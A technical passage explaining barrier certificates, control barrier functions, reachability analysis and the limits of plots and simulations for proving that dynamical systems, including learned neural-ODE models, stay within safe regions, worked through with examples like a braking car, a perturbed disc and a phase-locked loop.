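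The set B ≥ 0 is then no longer forward invariant, and the proof has to cover k consecutive applications of f̂. If f̂ is a network, this means analyzing a network k times as deep. An ordinary barrier with a better shape can sometimes serve the same purpose. In the example, B = 1 − max(|x₁|/2, |x₂|) never decreases from one step to the next.

### A car in front of a wall

A car drives straight towards a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and its input u is the braking, anywhere from zero to a maximum b:

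dd/dt = −v, dv/dt = −u.

A car at distance d from a wall drives toward it at speed v, and stays put once it has stopped. The specification is d ≥ 0, so the constraint function is h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which is negative at the wall for every moving car, however hard the driver brakes, so h is not a barrier. For example, the state with d = 0.1 m and v = 10 m/s satisfies the specification, but a crash is already certain.

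Under full braking the car needs a time v/b to stop and covers v²/(2b) on the way. This suggests

B = d − v²/(2b).

Its rate of change is

Ḃ = −v + (v/b)·u = −v·(1 − u/b).

With full braking, u = b and Ḃ = 0, so a car that starts with B ≥ 0 keeps B ≥ 0. The certified set is d ≥ v²/(2b). At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car needs at least 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop.

Now suppose a learned dynamics model, fitted to data from a drier road, assumes a maximum braking of 6 m/s². The same formula gives 100/12 ≈ 8.33 m. A real car that starts full braking at that distance, with 5 m/s² available, reaches the wall with

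v² = 100 − 2·5·8.33 ≈ 16.7, so v ≈ 4.1 m/s.

The certificate is correct for the model. But under the model's full braking Ḃ is exactly zero, so there is no margin at all, and on the real road B falls by v/6, or 1.7 m/s at the start. (The later section on the real system takes up how large a margin has to be.)

### Control barrier functions

Whether the car is safe depends on how someone brakes, so the certificate has to say something about inputs. A control barrier function is a function B for which, at every certified state, some permitted input u satisfies

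∇B(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)).

The inequality needs to hold for only one input, which the controller chooses, but it must hold for every possible disturbance. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller that always picks a suitable input keeps the system in the set, provided that the controller is locally Lipschitz and the gradient of B does not vanish on the set's boundary. Because they state the definition for a whole region around the certified set, it also ensures that the system returns to the set from outside.

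For the car the inequality becomes a minimum braking level:

u ≥ b·(1 − αB/v).

With b = 5 m/s², α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the car does not have to brake at 30 m. The minimum braking is 2.5 m/s² at 20 m, 3.75 m/s² at 15 m and the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. With a larger α, the driver can wait longer but must then brake harder.

The inequality can be enforced by what is often called a safety filter. Another controller, perhaps a trained network with no guarantee, proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the inequality. In many machines the input enters the dynamics linearly, so the inequality is linear in u and finding the nearest input is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. For the car, the filter applies the driver's braking or the minimum above, whichever is greater.

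The limit on the input belongs in the definition. If an engineer proves the inequality for unlimited braking, the filter may ask for 10 m/s² from brakes that deliver 5, and at that moment the guarantee is gone. Ames and colleagues describe one way of building the limits in. Choose a fixed emergency manoeuvre that respects them, and let B(x) be the lowest value that the constraint function takes if the manoeuvre starts now at x:

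B(x) = lowest h(x(t)) over all t ≥ 0, under the emergency manoeuvre.

With full braking as the manoeuvre, the distance is smallest at standstill, which again gives B = d − v²/(2b). A gentler manoeuvre of 3 m/s² gives a valid but smaller set, which requires 16.7 m at 10 m/s. For most systems, B has no closed-form expression, so B and its gradient have to be found by simulating the manoeuvre, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions.

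### The largest set that can be kept

Every control barrier function inside the specification certifies some part of the constraint set. The largest such part is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some permitted input signal keeps the system within the constraint set forever. For the car, the kernel is exactly d ≥ v²/(2b). The car can't brake harder than b, so if d is smaller than this, it cannot avoid hitting the wall.

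Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the kernel. It assigns to each state the value

V(x) = highest achievable value, over all input signals, of the lowest h(x(t)) over all t ≥ 0.

The kernel is the set V(x) ≥ 0 (assuming, as usual, that some signal attains the best value). Where V has a gradient, it satisfies

min{ h(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) } = 0.

The first term reflects that V can never exceed h, because the minimum over time includes the present. Where V is below h, the lowest value of h still lies ahead, and V stays constant under the best input until h reaches it. V is itself a control barrier function wherever it has a gradient, because the equation requires the second term to be nonnegative. With a disturbance, the maximum over inputs becomes a maximum over inputs of the minimum over disturbances.

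A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states, working with longer and longer horizons. It starts from V = h and repeatedly applies

new V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(state after a short time under u) }.

For the car at 10 m/s with b = 5, the first value is d. A horizon of 1 second gives d − 7.5, since the car travels 7.5 m in its first second of full braking. From 2 seconds onwards the value stays at d − 10. The earlier values are too optimistic, and stopping the computation at the 1-second horizon would mean accepting 7.5 m as enough when the car needs 10 m. The computation supports a claim about all future time only once the values have stopped changing, and even then the result includes rounding error from the grid.

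The grid is also the method's main limit. With 100 points per dimension, the two-dimensional example of the car before the wall needs 10,000 grid points, and the five-dimensional racing car of Wang and colleagues needs 10 billion. A smaller problem is that V can have kinks. It often has no gradient at states where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, so a safety filter that uses ∇V needs a rule for those states.

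### Constraints that the input reaches late

Braking changes the speed directly but changes the distance only through the speed. The first derivative of h = d is −v, which doesn't contain the input u, and the second derivative is u. This constraint has relative degree two, meaning that the input first appears in the second derivative. Position limits in force-driven machines usually have relative degree two.

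High-order barriers handle such constraints with a chain of functions. In the exponential version that Ames and colleagues present, one picks positive constants p₁ and p₂ and defines

ν₁ = ḣ + p₁h, ν₂ = ν̇₁ + p₂ν₁.

If the controller keeps ν₂ ≥ 0, then ν̇₁ ≥ −p₂ν₁, so ν₁ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Nonnegative ν₁ means ḣ ≥ −p₁h, so the same is also true of h. The certified states satisfy both h ≥ 0 and ν₁ ≥ 0. A constraint of higher relative degree needs a longer chain of these functions.

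For the car with p₁ = p₂ = p, the condition ν₁ ≥ 0 says v ≤ p·d, and ν₂ ≥ 0 requires

u ≥ 2pv − p²d.

With p = 0.5 per second, a car at 10 m/s needs 20 m of distance, and at exactly 20 m it has to brake at 5 m/s², its maximum. The method is easy to apply, but here it requires twice the distance that the kernel does. Choosing p = 1 would reduce the distance to 10 m, but the controller would then have to brake at 10 m/s² there. The chain does not account for input limits, so someone must check separately that the required input is always available. With p = 0.5, it is available at speeds up to 10 m/s.

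Ames and colleagues report a simulated two-legged robot that uses such barriers to walk across stepping stones. If the swinging foot stays inside one circle and outside another until the end of the step, it lands on the stone. Both circles limit the foot's position, which the motors affect only through its second derivative.

### Reshaping the disc

In the disc example there is no input, so the kernel is the largest forward invariant subset of the unit disc. Shrinking the disc does not produce a forward invariant set, as the previous section showed, but changing its shape does.

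A state that passes through the bad strip gains radius until the strip ends at θ₀ + 0.0105, where a(θ) returns to zero. Take the trajectory that just touches the unit circle at that angle and follow it backwards. Since dθ/dt = 1, its radius at an earlier angle θ satisfies

ln r(θ) = −∫ a(s) ds, with s running from θ to θ₀ + 0.0105.

Across the whole strip the integral is about 0.0025, so the trajectory enters the strip at radius exp(−0.0025), or about 0.9975. Before the strip it was spiralling inwards, so going further back the radius grows again. It reaches 1 where the total integral is zero:

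−0.1·(θ₀ + 0.0105 − θ) + 0.00495 = 0,

where 0.00495 is the area of the bump between θ and the end of the strip. This gives θ ≈ θ₀ − 0.039.

The new set's boundary is the unit circle, except on the arc from θ₀ − 0.039 to θ₀ + 0.0105 (about 2.8 degrees), where it is this trajectory. The trajectory lies at most 0.0025 inside the circle, just ahead of the bad strip, and meets the circle again just past the strip.

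The boundary condition holds at every point on the boundary. On the circular part, a(θ) is negative and the velocity points inwards. On the arc, the velocity runs along the boundary because the arc is itself a trajectory. The two parts meet in a corner at θ₀ − 0.039, where the velocity points inwards from the circle and along the arc, so it lies in the tangent cone. After one lap, the state that touched the circle is at a radius of about 0.54.

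No larger invariant subset exists. A state between the arc and the circle has a slightly larger radius than the boundary trajectory at the same angle. The ratio of the two radii stays constant, so the state is outside the disc when the strip ends. The excluded region is about 0.002% of the disc's area.

This set has no margin along the arc, where the slightest outward error would push the state across. Giving up a little more of the disc provides one. The average of a(θ) round the circle is about −0.099. Let g(θ) be the function whose slope is a(θ) + 0.099, with the unrounded average in place of 0.099 so that g returns to its starting value after a lap, and set its highest value to zero. Then define

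B = g(θ) − ln r.

Because ln r changes at the rate a(θ),

Ḃ = a(θ) + 0.099 − a(θ) = 0.099

at every state except the origin, where B is infinite and the formula does not apply. The certified set is r ≤ exp(g(θ)). It lies within the unit disc, and its boundary is at most about 0.0053 inside the circle. Pulling the boundary in about twice as far has turned a margin of zero into a uniform one.

### Barriers and Lyapunov functions

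Lyapunov functions are related to barriers and predate them, but they prove that a system settles at a resting point. A Lyapunov function V is zero at that point, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory except the one that stays there. *LLM2Cert* (2026) lists the conditions for both kinds of function and adds that V must grow without limit in every direction if the proof is to cover all starting states. A barrier proof involves no resting point and uses only the level B = 0.

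Whether a system settles is independent of whether it stays safe. We can prove with V = (T − 100)² that the tank settles at 100 °C when its heater is at 8 °C per minute, but it exceeds the 80 °C limit on the way. A state that starts in the unit disc and circles the origin at constant radius never settles, but it stays in the disc.

A Lyapunov function can still supply a barrier. Since V never rises, every set V ≤ c is forward invariant, and B = c − V certifies any such set that fits inside the constraint set. With the heater at 5 °C per minute, V = (T − 70)² falls along trajectories. The largest such set within 40 °C to 80 °C runs from 60 °C to 80 °C, which is half of the range, even though the whole range is invariant. Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive because it also makes every smaller level set invariant, which safety doesn't require.

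### When no barrier turns up

Abate and colleagues observe that checking a candidate barrier is often quick, while finding one is much harder. In their autonomous-driving example, FOSSIL, a program that trains candidate networks and then checks them, produced a valid certificate in 78% of cases. The rate rose to 99% when a second network, trained for 10 hours beforehand, proposed the candidates. Most of the original failures probably came from the search, since better candidates do not make an unsafe system safe.

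A search may also fail because it covers the wrong family of functions. A system with no quadratic certificate may still have one of degree four. Occasionally, theory shows that a narrow family is enough. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study discrete-time systems in which a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state, with unsafe sets that contain every state above any of their members. Whenever such a system is safe, it has a barrier that changes in only one direction as the state grows. Searching only for such barriers let them certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables.

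If a barrier certificate can be any function, whether every safe system has one depends on whether time is discrete or continuous. In discrete time, every safe system has one, as Alavi and colleagues recall. An example is the function that equals 1 on all states the system can reach and −1 on all others, but it is useful only to someone who already knows the reachable states.

In continuous time B must be differentiable, and a safe system may have no certificate that satisfies the strict inequality. Pure rotation is an example, with initial states inside radius 0.5 and unsafe states outside radius 1. Any continuous B that separates the two sets is zero at some state between them. The strict inequality requires B to rise from zero there, but the system returns to that state after one lap. B must therefore come back down to zero at some point on the lap, where its rate of change cannot be positive.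 B = 0.5 − r² satisfies the weaker condition of Prajna and Jadbabaie, which allows B to stay constant.

Rotation is a borderline case because even the smallest steady outward drift would eventually carry the state past radius 1. A robustly safe system, by contrast, stays safe even when its velocity deviates at every moment by up to some fixed ε > 0. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves that every robustly safe system has a barrier certificate with the strict inequality under fairly mild conditions: f is smooth, the safe states form a bounded set, and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch even at their edges. The proof builds B from a set that the system cannot leave despite the deviations. Near the edge of this set, B is the time since the trajectory crossed into it, with negative values before the crossing. B therefore rises by one per unit of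 time, and a final smoothing step makes it differentiable.

Under Ratschan's conditions, a proof that no barrier of any form exists would imply that some arbitrarily small change to the velocities would make the system unsafe. A failed search does not prove that no barrier exists, and the system may still be safe with plenty of margin. Proving that a system is unsafe requires a trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one.

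## What vector-field plots and simulations can show

Few engineers start with a barrier certificate. They plot the model first, as arrows for the velocities on a grid or along the edge of the region, with some simulated trajectories drawn on top. If nothing in the picture leaves the region, the argument for safety usually runs like this:

1. The plotted arrows on the boundary point inwards.
2. The velocities at all other boundary states point inwards too.
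3. The plot shows every dimension of the state that matters.
4. The computed curves are the model's true trajectories.
5. Therefore the region is forward invariant.

Only line 1 can be read off the plot. Lines 1 to 3 together amount to the boundary condition, so they would be enough without simulated curves. But nobody has checked the velocities between the arrows, and people add simulated curves largely to make up for that.

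### Between the arrows

The disc with the weak spot fails the boundary condition on a strip about 1.2 degrees wide. Suppose an engineer draws 72 evenly spaced arrows on the circle, one every 5 degrees, and the strip is equally likely to lie anywhere relative to them. The chance that an arrow lands in the strip is the strip's width divided by the spacing:

0.02096 / (2π/72) = 0.02096 / 0.08727 ≈ 0.24.

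In the other 76% of cases, all 72 arrows point inwards even though the disc is not forward invariant. An arrow at the centre of the strip would be easy to spot because it would lean outwards by 11 degrees from the tangent, while ordinary arrows lean inwards by 6 degrees.

With 300 arrows the spacing is 1.2 degrees and one of them always hits the strip, but the engineer would have to know the strip's width to choose that number. If the bump were ten times narrower, 72 arrows would find it 2.4% of the time and a guaranteed hit would take about 3,000. The next section explains how to use the Lipschitz constant of f̂ to work out how close together samples must be to rule out a missed strip. The number of arrows needed grows quickly with dimension. The racing car's state space is five-dimensional, so its regions have four-dimensional boundaries, and 72 values in each of four directions make about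 27 million arrows.

Many plotting programs compute streamlines from velocities on a grid and interpolate between grid points. These streamlines look more complete than arrows because they are continuous, but they contain no more evidence than the grid velocities. Along a straight edge of the safe region, any weighted average of two inward velocities also points inward, so the plot cannot show an exit between two grid points with inward velocities, even if the model has one there.

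### Random starts

Simulation fares worse than the arrows on this example, at least if the starting states are spread evenly over the disc. A trajectory leaves the disc only if it starts in the sliver that the previous section cut away, which runs from θ₁ = θ₀ − 0.039 to θ₂ = θ₀ + 0.0105, a length of 0.0495 radians. Its depth at angle θ is very nearly the integral of a(s) from θ to θ₂. Adding up the depths gives the area:

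area ≈ ∫ a(s)·(s − θ₁) ds, with s running from θ₁ to θ₂.

The bump contributes 18.8 × 10⁻⁵ to this integral, and the steady inward pull takes away 0.1 × 0.0495²/2, or 12.2 × 10⁻⁵. That leaves about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by the disc's area, π, gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so about 2 starts in 100,000 lead to an exit. The chance that 1,000 independent runs include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000021)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.021,

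or about 2%. For a 95% chance the engineer would need some 143,000 runs.

Starting the runs at the edge of the disc helps a great deal. Every start on the circle between θ₁ and θ₂ leads to an exit, and this arc is 0.0495/2π, or 0.79%, of the circle. A thousand random starts on the circle include at least one such state with a probability of 99.96%. The exit can still go undetected, because the trajectory rises at most 0.0025 above the circle and stays outside for about 0.05 time units or less. A log that stores the state every 0.1 time units can miss it, and on a plot with a disc 10 cm across, the curve would pass at most an eighth of a millimetre outside the line.

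These odds apply only to this vector field. A model with a wide outward region would fail in the first few runs. If the starting points are drawn at random, a thousand safe runs support a bound on the probability of leaving the safe region (given in a later section), but they don't show that every starting point is safe.

### Dimensions left out of the picture

A screen has two dimensions, and most models have more. One way round this is a slice, which fixes the remaining coordinates at chosen values and plots the velocities in the other two. Take a disc without a weak spot but with a third state z:

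dθ/dt = 1, dr/dt = r(z − 0.1), dz/dt = −z.

The specification is r ≤ 1 and |z| ≤ 0.5. Since z decays to zero from every start, z = 0 is the natural slice to plot. In that slice every boundary arrow has an inward component of 0.1, and a trajectory that starts in the slice stays in it, so the picture is correct as far as it goes. Now start at r = 0.9 and z = 0.5. After a time t,

ln r = ln 0.9 + 0.5(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − 0.1t.

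The radius peaks at 0.9·e^0.239 ≈ 1.14 when t = ln 5 ≈ 1.6. The state has left the region well before z settles. Any slice with z above 0.1 would have shown outward arrows.

A projection plots the whole trajectory but shows only the chosen coordinates. If the specification is the unit ball in three dimensions, the state (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) violates it, because the squares add up to 1.08. Projected onto the first two axes, the same state lies at radius 0.85, inside the unit circle. In *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017) plot an oscillation of a four-state aircraft model using angle of attack, pitch rate and elevator deflection. They leave out the internal state of the elevator's actuator, on which the rate limit acts. The plot shows that the model oscillates, but not when the actuator is at its limit.

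Many plots give all arrows the same length so that slow regions remain legible, but this hides the margin. The tank warms by 3 °C per minute at 40 °C and cools by 1 °C per minute at 80 °C, yet arrows of equal length make both points look equally safe. The unmodelled reaction, which adds 1.5 °C per minute, would reverse the arrow at 80 °C.

If a plot's axes have different scales, an arrow can appear to point into the safe region when the velocity leads out of it. Suppose x₁ runs from 0 to 100 and x₂ from 0 to 1 on a square plot, and the safe region lies below the diagonal, where h = x₁/100 − x₂ is positive. The velocity (1, 0.5) changes h at a rate of 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49, so a state on the diagonal leaves the safe region. If the plotting program ignores the axis scales and draws the arrow with slope 0.5, the arrow rises at about 27 degrees. The diagonal rises at 45 degrees, so the arrow seems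 to point into the safe region.

### Computed curves can be wrong

A solver computes a simulated trajectory by evaluating the vector field at a limited number of states. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is very accurate on pure rotation, evaluates the field at the start, middle and end of each step. With a step of 0.1 and the disc's equations in polar coordinates, these evaluations are 0.05 radians apart, more than twice the width of the weak strip.

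With the same solver and step size, a simulation can miss a real exit from the disc for one starting point and show a false exit for another. When the trajectory starts on the unit circle at θ₀ − 0.025, all three angles the solver samples in the first step miss the strip, and the computed radius after the step is 0.990. The true trajectory leaves the disc during that step, reaching a radius of 1.0014. When the trajectory starts at θ₀ − 0.05, the middle of the step falls exactly on θ₀, so the solver gives the bump far too much weight and the computed radius is 1.010. The true trajectory from there never leaves the disc.

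Variable-step solvers estimate their error and shorten the step when the estimate is too large. They typically compute the estimate by comparing two approximations of different accuracy, both built from evaluated velocities. If none of those evaluations falls in the strip, the two approximations agree closely and the solver does not shorten the step.

The error tolerance can also be too large for the scale of the state. MathWorks' *Improved Behavior of Auto Tolerance in R2017a* (2017) describes a case in Simulink, the company's program for simulating block diagrams. For each state, Simulink accepts an error up to the absolute tolerance or the relative tolerance times the state's size, whichever is larger. Older versions set the absolute tolerance to at least 10⁻⁶ by default. The state in the example was smaller than 10⁻⁶, so Simulink accepted almost any answer, even with the relative tolerance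 tightened to 10⁻⁶. The plotted curve overshot its final value, which a first-order system like this one cannot do. If the final value had been a safety limit, the plot would have shown a violation that the equations rule out. The newer default sets the absolute tolerance according to the relative one, which gives an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁹ here and removes the overshoot.

MathWorks' *Relative tolerance*, a page of the Simulink documentation, recommends checking a result by simulating again with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead of the default 10⁻³ and treating the solution as converged if little changes. This catches many errors, but it isn't a proof, because two runs that both step over a narrow strip also agree.

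### A circuit that locks only in the simulation

*Limitations of PLL simulation* (Bianchi, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2015) reports a case in which two simulators give the wrong qualitative answer at their default settings. A phase-locked loop (PLL) is a circuit that adjusts an oscillator until it keeps step with an incoming signal, and it is widely used in navigation receivers and telecommunications equipment. The circuit model has known equations and no learned parts.

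It has two states, the filter state x and the phase difference θ between the signal and the oscillator. With the filter constants τ₁ = 0.0448 and τ₂ = 0.0185, an oscillator gain of 500 and an initial frequency gap of 178.9, the equations are approximately

dx/dt = −15.8x + 0.354 sin θ,

dθ/dt = 178.9 − 7,899x − 73.1 sin θ.

The loop is locked when both rates are zero, at x ≈ 0.016 and sin θ ≈ 0.716. In a Simulink simulation starting from x = 0.1318 and θ = 0, the loop locks when the relative tolerance is set to "auto" but oscillates indefinitely when the tolerance is 10⁻³ or smaller. Bianchi and colleagues rebuilt the circuit in SIMetrix, a commercial version of the circuit simulator SPICE, and got the same two outcomes. The loop locked with default settings and oscillated with a step of 1 millisecond.

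The setting that changed the Simulink result was probably the step size. According to MathWorks, "auto" means 10⁻³ for the setting originally reported, at least in the current version, so switching between the two should do nothing. On the model's download page, *Hidden oscillations in PLL*, Yuldashev (2026) tells users to switch the simulation step between "auto" and 10⁻³. *Hidden attractors in dynamical models of phase-locked loop circuits*, a follow-up by four of the five original authors (Kuznetsov, Leonov and colleagues, 2017), varies the maximum step size. The loop locks with "auto" and oscillates with 10⁻⁴. They find the same reversal in NGSPICE, a free version of SPICE, between steps of 10 and 1 milliseconds, and in two related circuits called Costas loops. The effect therefore seems solid, even if the original report named the wrong setting.

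The cause is a pair of periodic orbits that lie close together. On each orbit, the phase difference keeps growing and x repeats on every turn, so the loop never locks. Nearby trajectories approach the stable orbit and move away from the unstable one on both sides. A trajectory that starts at θ = 0 and x = 0.005 approaches the stable orbit. With the same θ and x = 0.00555, it starts just beyond the unstable orbit, and the loop locks. A solver whose steps are coarser than the gap between the orbits can carry the state across both, from the side where the loop oscillates forever to the side where it locks.

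Rerunning the model with a smaller step would have revealed the error, and the paper does not report how often such cases occur. But the example shows that a solver can give wrong results even for a simple model with two states and a sine, and neural ODEs use the same kinds of solver.

### Hidden attractors

The stable orbit in the phase-locked loop is a hidden attractor. An attractor is a set of states that trajectories from all nearby starting points approach, and its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it. An equilibrium is a state where the velocity is zero. Kuznetsov (2015), in *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models*, calls an attractor self-excited if its basin contains points arbitrarily close to some equilibrium, and hidden otherwise.

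The standard way to look for attractors is to find the equilibria, start a simulation close to an unstable one and see where it goes. This finds the Lorenz attractor, for example, from any of the Lorenz system's three equilibria. Hidden attractors are those this method cannot find, because simulations started close enough to an equilibrium never reach them. Kuznetsov knows of no standard way to predict whether a system has one.

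Even a system whose only equilibrium is stable can have a hidden oscillation. In 1957 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman conjectured that a certain class of feedback loops would always settle at their single equilibrium if they passed a family of linear stability tests. Mathematicians have since found counterexamples that pass every test but still oscillate from some starting states. In a safety check, simulations started near the normal operating point may therefore all settle, even though a larger disturbance would send the system into an oscillation that crosses its limits.

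Kuznetsov connects this with the 1992 crash of a YF-22, a prototype fighter aircraft, citing an earlier paper that describes it as a case where stability in simulations did not carry over to the real control system. This brief remark does not establish that a hidden oscillation caused the crash. Andrievsky and colleagues study the mechanism in models of an aircraft that is unstable without its controller and whose elevator can move no faster than 10 degrees per second.

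They find the oscillation by continuation. They begin with a version of the model in which the nonlinear term is weak, using a classical approximation to choose the starting point. They then strengthen the term in stages, starting each simulation from the last state of the previous one. If the oscillation persists when the term reaches full strength, they have located it in the original model. If it disappears before then, the original model may still have other oscillations. Even when they locate an oscillation, the evidence comes from a finite computation, and Andrievsky and colleagues warn that a long-lived transient can be hard to tell from a sustained oscillation.

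### Runs that end too early

A run that is safe until time T leaves open what happens at T + ε. With the tank's heater at 8 °C per minute, liquid that starts at 40 °C follows

T(t) = 100 − 60·exp(−0.1t).

After 10 minutes, the simulated temperature is 77.9 °C and the run looks safe, but the temperature passes 80 °C one minute later. Checking the boundary at 80 °C reveals the problem without any simulation.

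Finite simulations could prove that trajectories never leave a set if they covered every starting state in it. If every trajectory that starts in the set stays there for one minute, it ends that minute at a state in the set, so it stays for another minute, and so on indefinitely. The time limit matters only because simulations test just a sample of starting states. A simulation can also justifiably stop early if it has entered a smaller set already proved forward invariant.

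### Where plots are strong

A single correctly computed arrow pointing out of the set at its boundary disproves invariance, because invariance requires that no velocity on the boundary point outward. Rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁵ are too small to change the sign of a Lie derivative of −0.4. The arrow disproves invariance even if the plot omits some dimensions, provided its state lies on the boundary of the full set and the calculation uses the full velocity.

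A simulated exit is weaker evidence because it may come from solver error. Evaluating the velocity at boundary states near the apparent crossing provides a check. In the disc example, the simulated trajectory from θ₀ − 0.05 was wrong, but checking the circle near the angle θ₀ would still have found a real outward velocity. If the check finds no outward velocity, the simulation can then be rerun with a smaller time step.

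Plots are also the quickest way to find mistakes before running a verifier for hours. Arrows that all point outwards usually mean a sign error in h or in the model. A plot of the Lie derivative along the boundary shows where the margin is smallest, so the engineer knows where to collect data or which part of the region to exclude.

### Pictures that belong to a proof

For systems with two states, mathematicians prove invariance with arguments that resemble reading a plot. They can often cut the region's boundary curve into a few pieces and use algebra to find the sign of the outward velocity on each. A piece of a trajectory can also serve as part of the boundary, like the arc in the reshaped disc, because no other trajectory can cross it if solutions are unique. This use of a trajectory does not extend to three dimensions, where a curve cannot separate one region from another.

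*A Mathematical Characterization of Neural Activation Induced by Temporal Interference Stimulation* (2026) uses such a construction for a two-state model of a nerve cell under electrical stimulation. A constant c between −1 and 1 represents the stimulation, and one region has to work for every value of c. The proof starts with the limit in which the slower state does not move. It then alters the region slightly to allow for slow movement, using the trajectory for c = −1, followed backwards from a chosen point, as part of the boundary. At every boundary point, the velocity for each c points inwards or along the edge. The figure labels the curves and points to help readers follow the proof, but the proof is valid without it. Bianchi and colleagues likewise recommend phase-plane analysis to determine whether a phase-locked loop locks.

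Interval arithmetic lets a computer do something similar. Instead of evaluating the model at one state, the program evaluates it on a whole range of states and returns bounds that certainly contain every result, with rounding errors included. Replace the 72 arrows on the disc by the 72 arcs between them. On an arc whose nearest point is 0.02 radians from θ₀, the bump is at most 0.3·e⁻⁴, so

a(θ) ≤ −0.1 + 0.3·e⁻⁴ ≈ −0.0945

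at every angle of the arc, including those that nobody plotted. All arcs that do not touch the weak strip pass in this way. An arc that contains the strip returns a range from −0.1 to 0.2, which decides nothing, and the program cuts it in half and tries again. After at most four rounds of halving, one of the pieces lies wholly inside the strip. Its lower bound is positive, which proves that the disc is not forward invariant. Seventy-two arrows miss the strip three times out of four, but 72 arcs cannot miss it. For a network with many layers the bounds are much looser than in this one-line formula, and keeping them tight is a large part of the next section.

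### A trained field and its figure

*Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) contains both theorems and figures, which support different claims. The paper builds a network whose velocity is exactly zero at chosen states, making them equilibria. For fixed hidden layers, these conditions are linear equations in the output weights, so the method solves them directly and trains only the remaining free parameters. The paper proves that the equilibria are correct at every step of training, apart from rounding, if the hidden features at the chosen states are linearly independent. A further theorem shows that a sufficiently wide network of this kind can approximate any continuous field with those equilibria to any tolerance on a bounded region. It does not establish whether training will find such a network.

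The test system describes two species with population sizes x and y that compete for a resource:

dx/dt = x(3 − x) − 2xy, dy/dt = y(2 − y) − xy.

A figure shows the true field, the field learned in one training run, and a map of the error between them. The two fields look alike. Over five training runs, the typical root-mean-square error on a grid of 250 by 250 points was 0.0038, and the typical largest error was 0.10, about 27 times as large.

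Pacifico and colleagues mention that the square with x and y between 0 and 4 is forward invariant, but they claim this only for the true field. The boundary condition shows how much of this would carry over to the learned field. On the side x = 4, the true dx/dt is −4 − 8y, so the margin is at least 4. On the side y = 4, it is at least 8. Errors of 0.1 are harmless on these sides, though the grid does not cover the states between its points. But on the side x = 0, the true dx/dt is zero, as is dy/dt on the side y = 0, so neither side has any margin. If the learned field is off by even 0.001 in the outward direction anywhere on these two sides, the square is no longer forward invariant and the model predicts a negative population. The exact equilibria fix the velocity at only three states on these sides, (0, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 0).

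Simulated trajectories help little with this part of the boundary. The paper's 500 test runs start with x and y between 0.2 and 3.5, away from the sides that have no margin. In another experiment, Pacifico and colleagues trained networks on recorded trajectories. Because these trajectories move away from the origin, only 0.02% of the observations lay within 0.25 of it. An ordinary network without the built-in equilibria typically gave a speed of 1.3 at the origin, where the true speed is zero. Yet in every training run, at least 496 of its 500 test trajectories finished closest to the correct equilibrium.

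## Proving the inequality at every state

Checking that the velocity points inward at 72 angles on the disc's edge doesn't prove that it points inward at the angles between them. If the engineer also knows how fast the velocity can change with angle, each sample can show that the velocity points inward over a whole stretch of the edge. A proof then needs only enough samples for these stretches to cover the whole edge.

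### From samples to a covering

In the disc example, the boundary condition is a(θ) ≤ 0 at every angle. The function a is steepest on the flanks of the bump, where its slope reaches (0.3/0.01)·√(2/e) ≈ 25.73. This is its Lipschitz constant. Suppose an engineer has a retrained model with the same constant, evaluates it at angles Δ apart, and finds a ≤ −0.1 at every one. No angle is further than Δ/2 from a sample, so at every angle

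a(θ) ≤ −0.1 + 25.73·Δ/2.

The right-hand side is at most zero if Δ ≤ 0.2/25.73 ≈ 0.0078 radians, which takes 809 samples for the full circle. On the original disc, at least two samples from the same grid fall in the weak strip.

A smaller margin requires more samples. If the samples only showed a ≤ −0.01, the engineer would need about 8,100 of them, and with a margin of zero no finite number would be enough. Adding dimensions increases the number far more. A region in six dimensions has a five-dimensional boundary, and 809 values in each of five directions make about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ points, which would take four days to check at a billion states per second. Even that grid is too coarse, because the corner of a five-dimensional grid cell is √5 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. Shrinking the spacing to compensate multiplies the number of points by about 56 and increases the time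 to more than seven months.

For a general region, the function to sample is the Lie derivative ∇h·f̂, and its Lipschitz constant is at most

(constant of ∇h)·(highest speed) + (largest length of ∇h)·(constant of f̂).

On the disc this gives 2 × 1.02 + 2 × 27, or about 56. The loosest part of this estimate is usually the bound on the Lipschitz constant of f̂. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a valid bound, but it can be far too high, especially in deep networks, where the overestimates multiply. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, but each of its two layers has norm √2, so the bound is 2.

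### A segway that provably stays up

Huang and colleagues built FI-ODE around a covering of this kind. Their safe sets are ellipsoids, V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c, with a positive definite matrix P, so in the notation used here h = c − V. It is hard to space points evenly on an ellipsoid in several dimensions. They therefore lay a regular grid with spacing r over the surrounding space and keep each grid point s that satisfies

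(√c − d√λ)² ≤ V(s) ≤ (√c + d√λ)², where d = r√n/2.

Here n is the number of state variables and λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. The covering theorem guarantees that every boundary state has a kept grid point within r/2 in each coordinate. A boundary state and its nearest grid point differ by at most r/2 in each coordinate, so they are at most d apart. √V behaves like a length, and a move of length d changes it by at most d√λ. Since √V equals √c on the boundary, the nearest grid point lies in the shell that the inequality describes.

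Boxes of side r around the kept points therefore cover the whole boundary, whereas random samples could leave gaps. The next step is to use CROWN, the bounding method that α,β-CROWN extends, to prove that V decreases on each box.

FI-ODE also covers uncertain parameters. If a parameter vector p may be off by up to ε, the set stays forward invariant when, at every boundary state,

∇V·f ≤ −ε·L_V·L_p.

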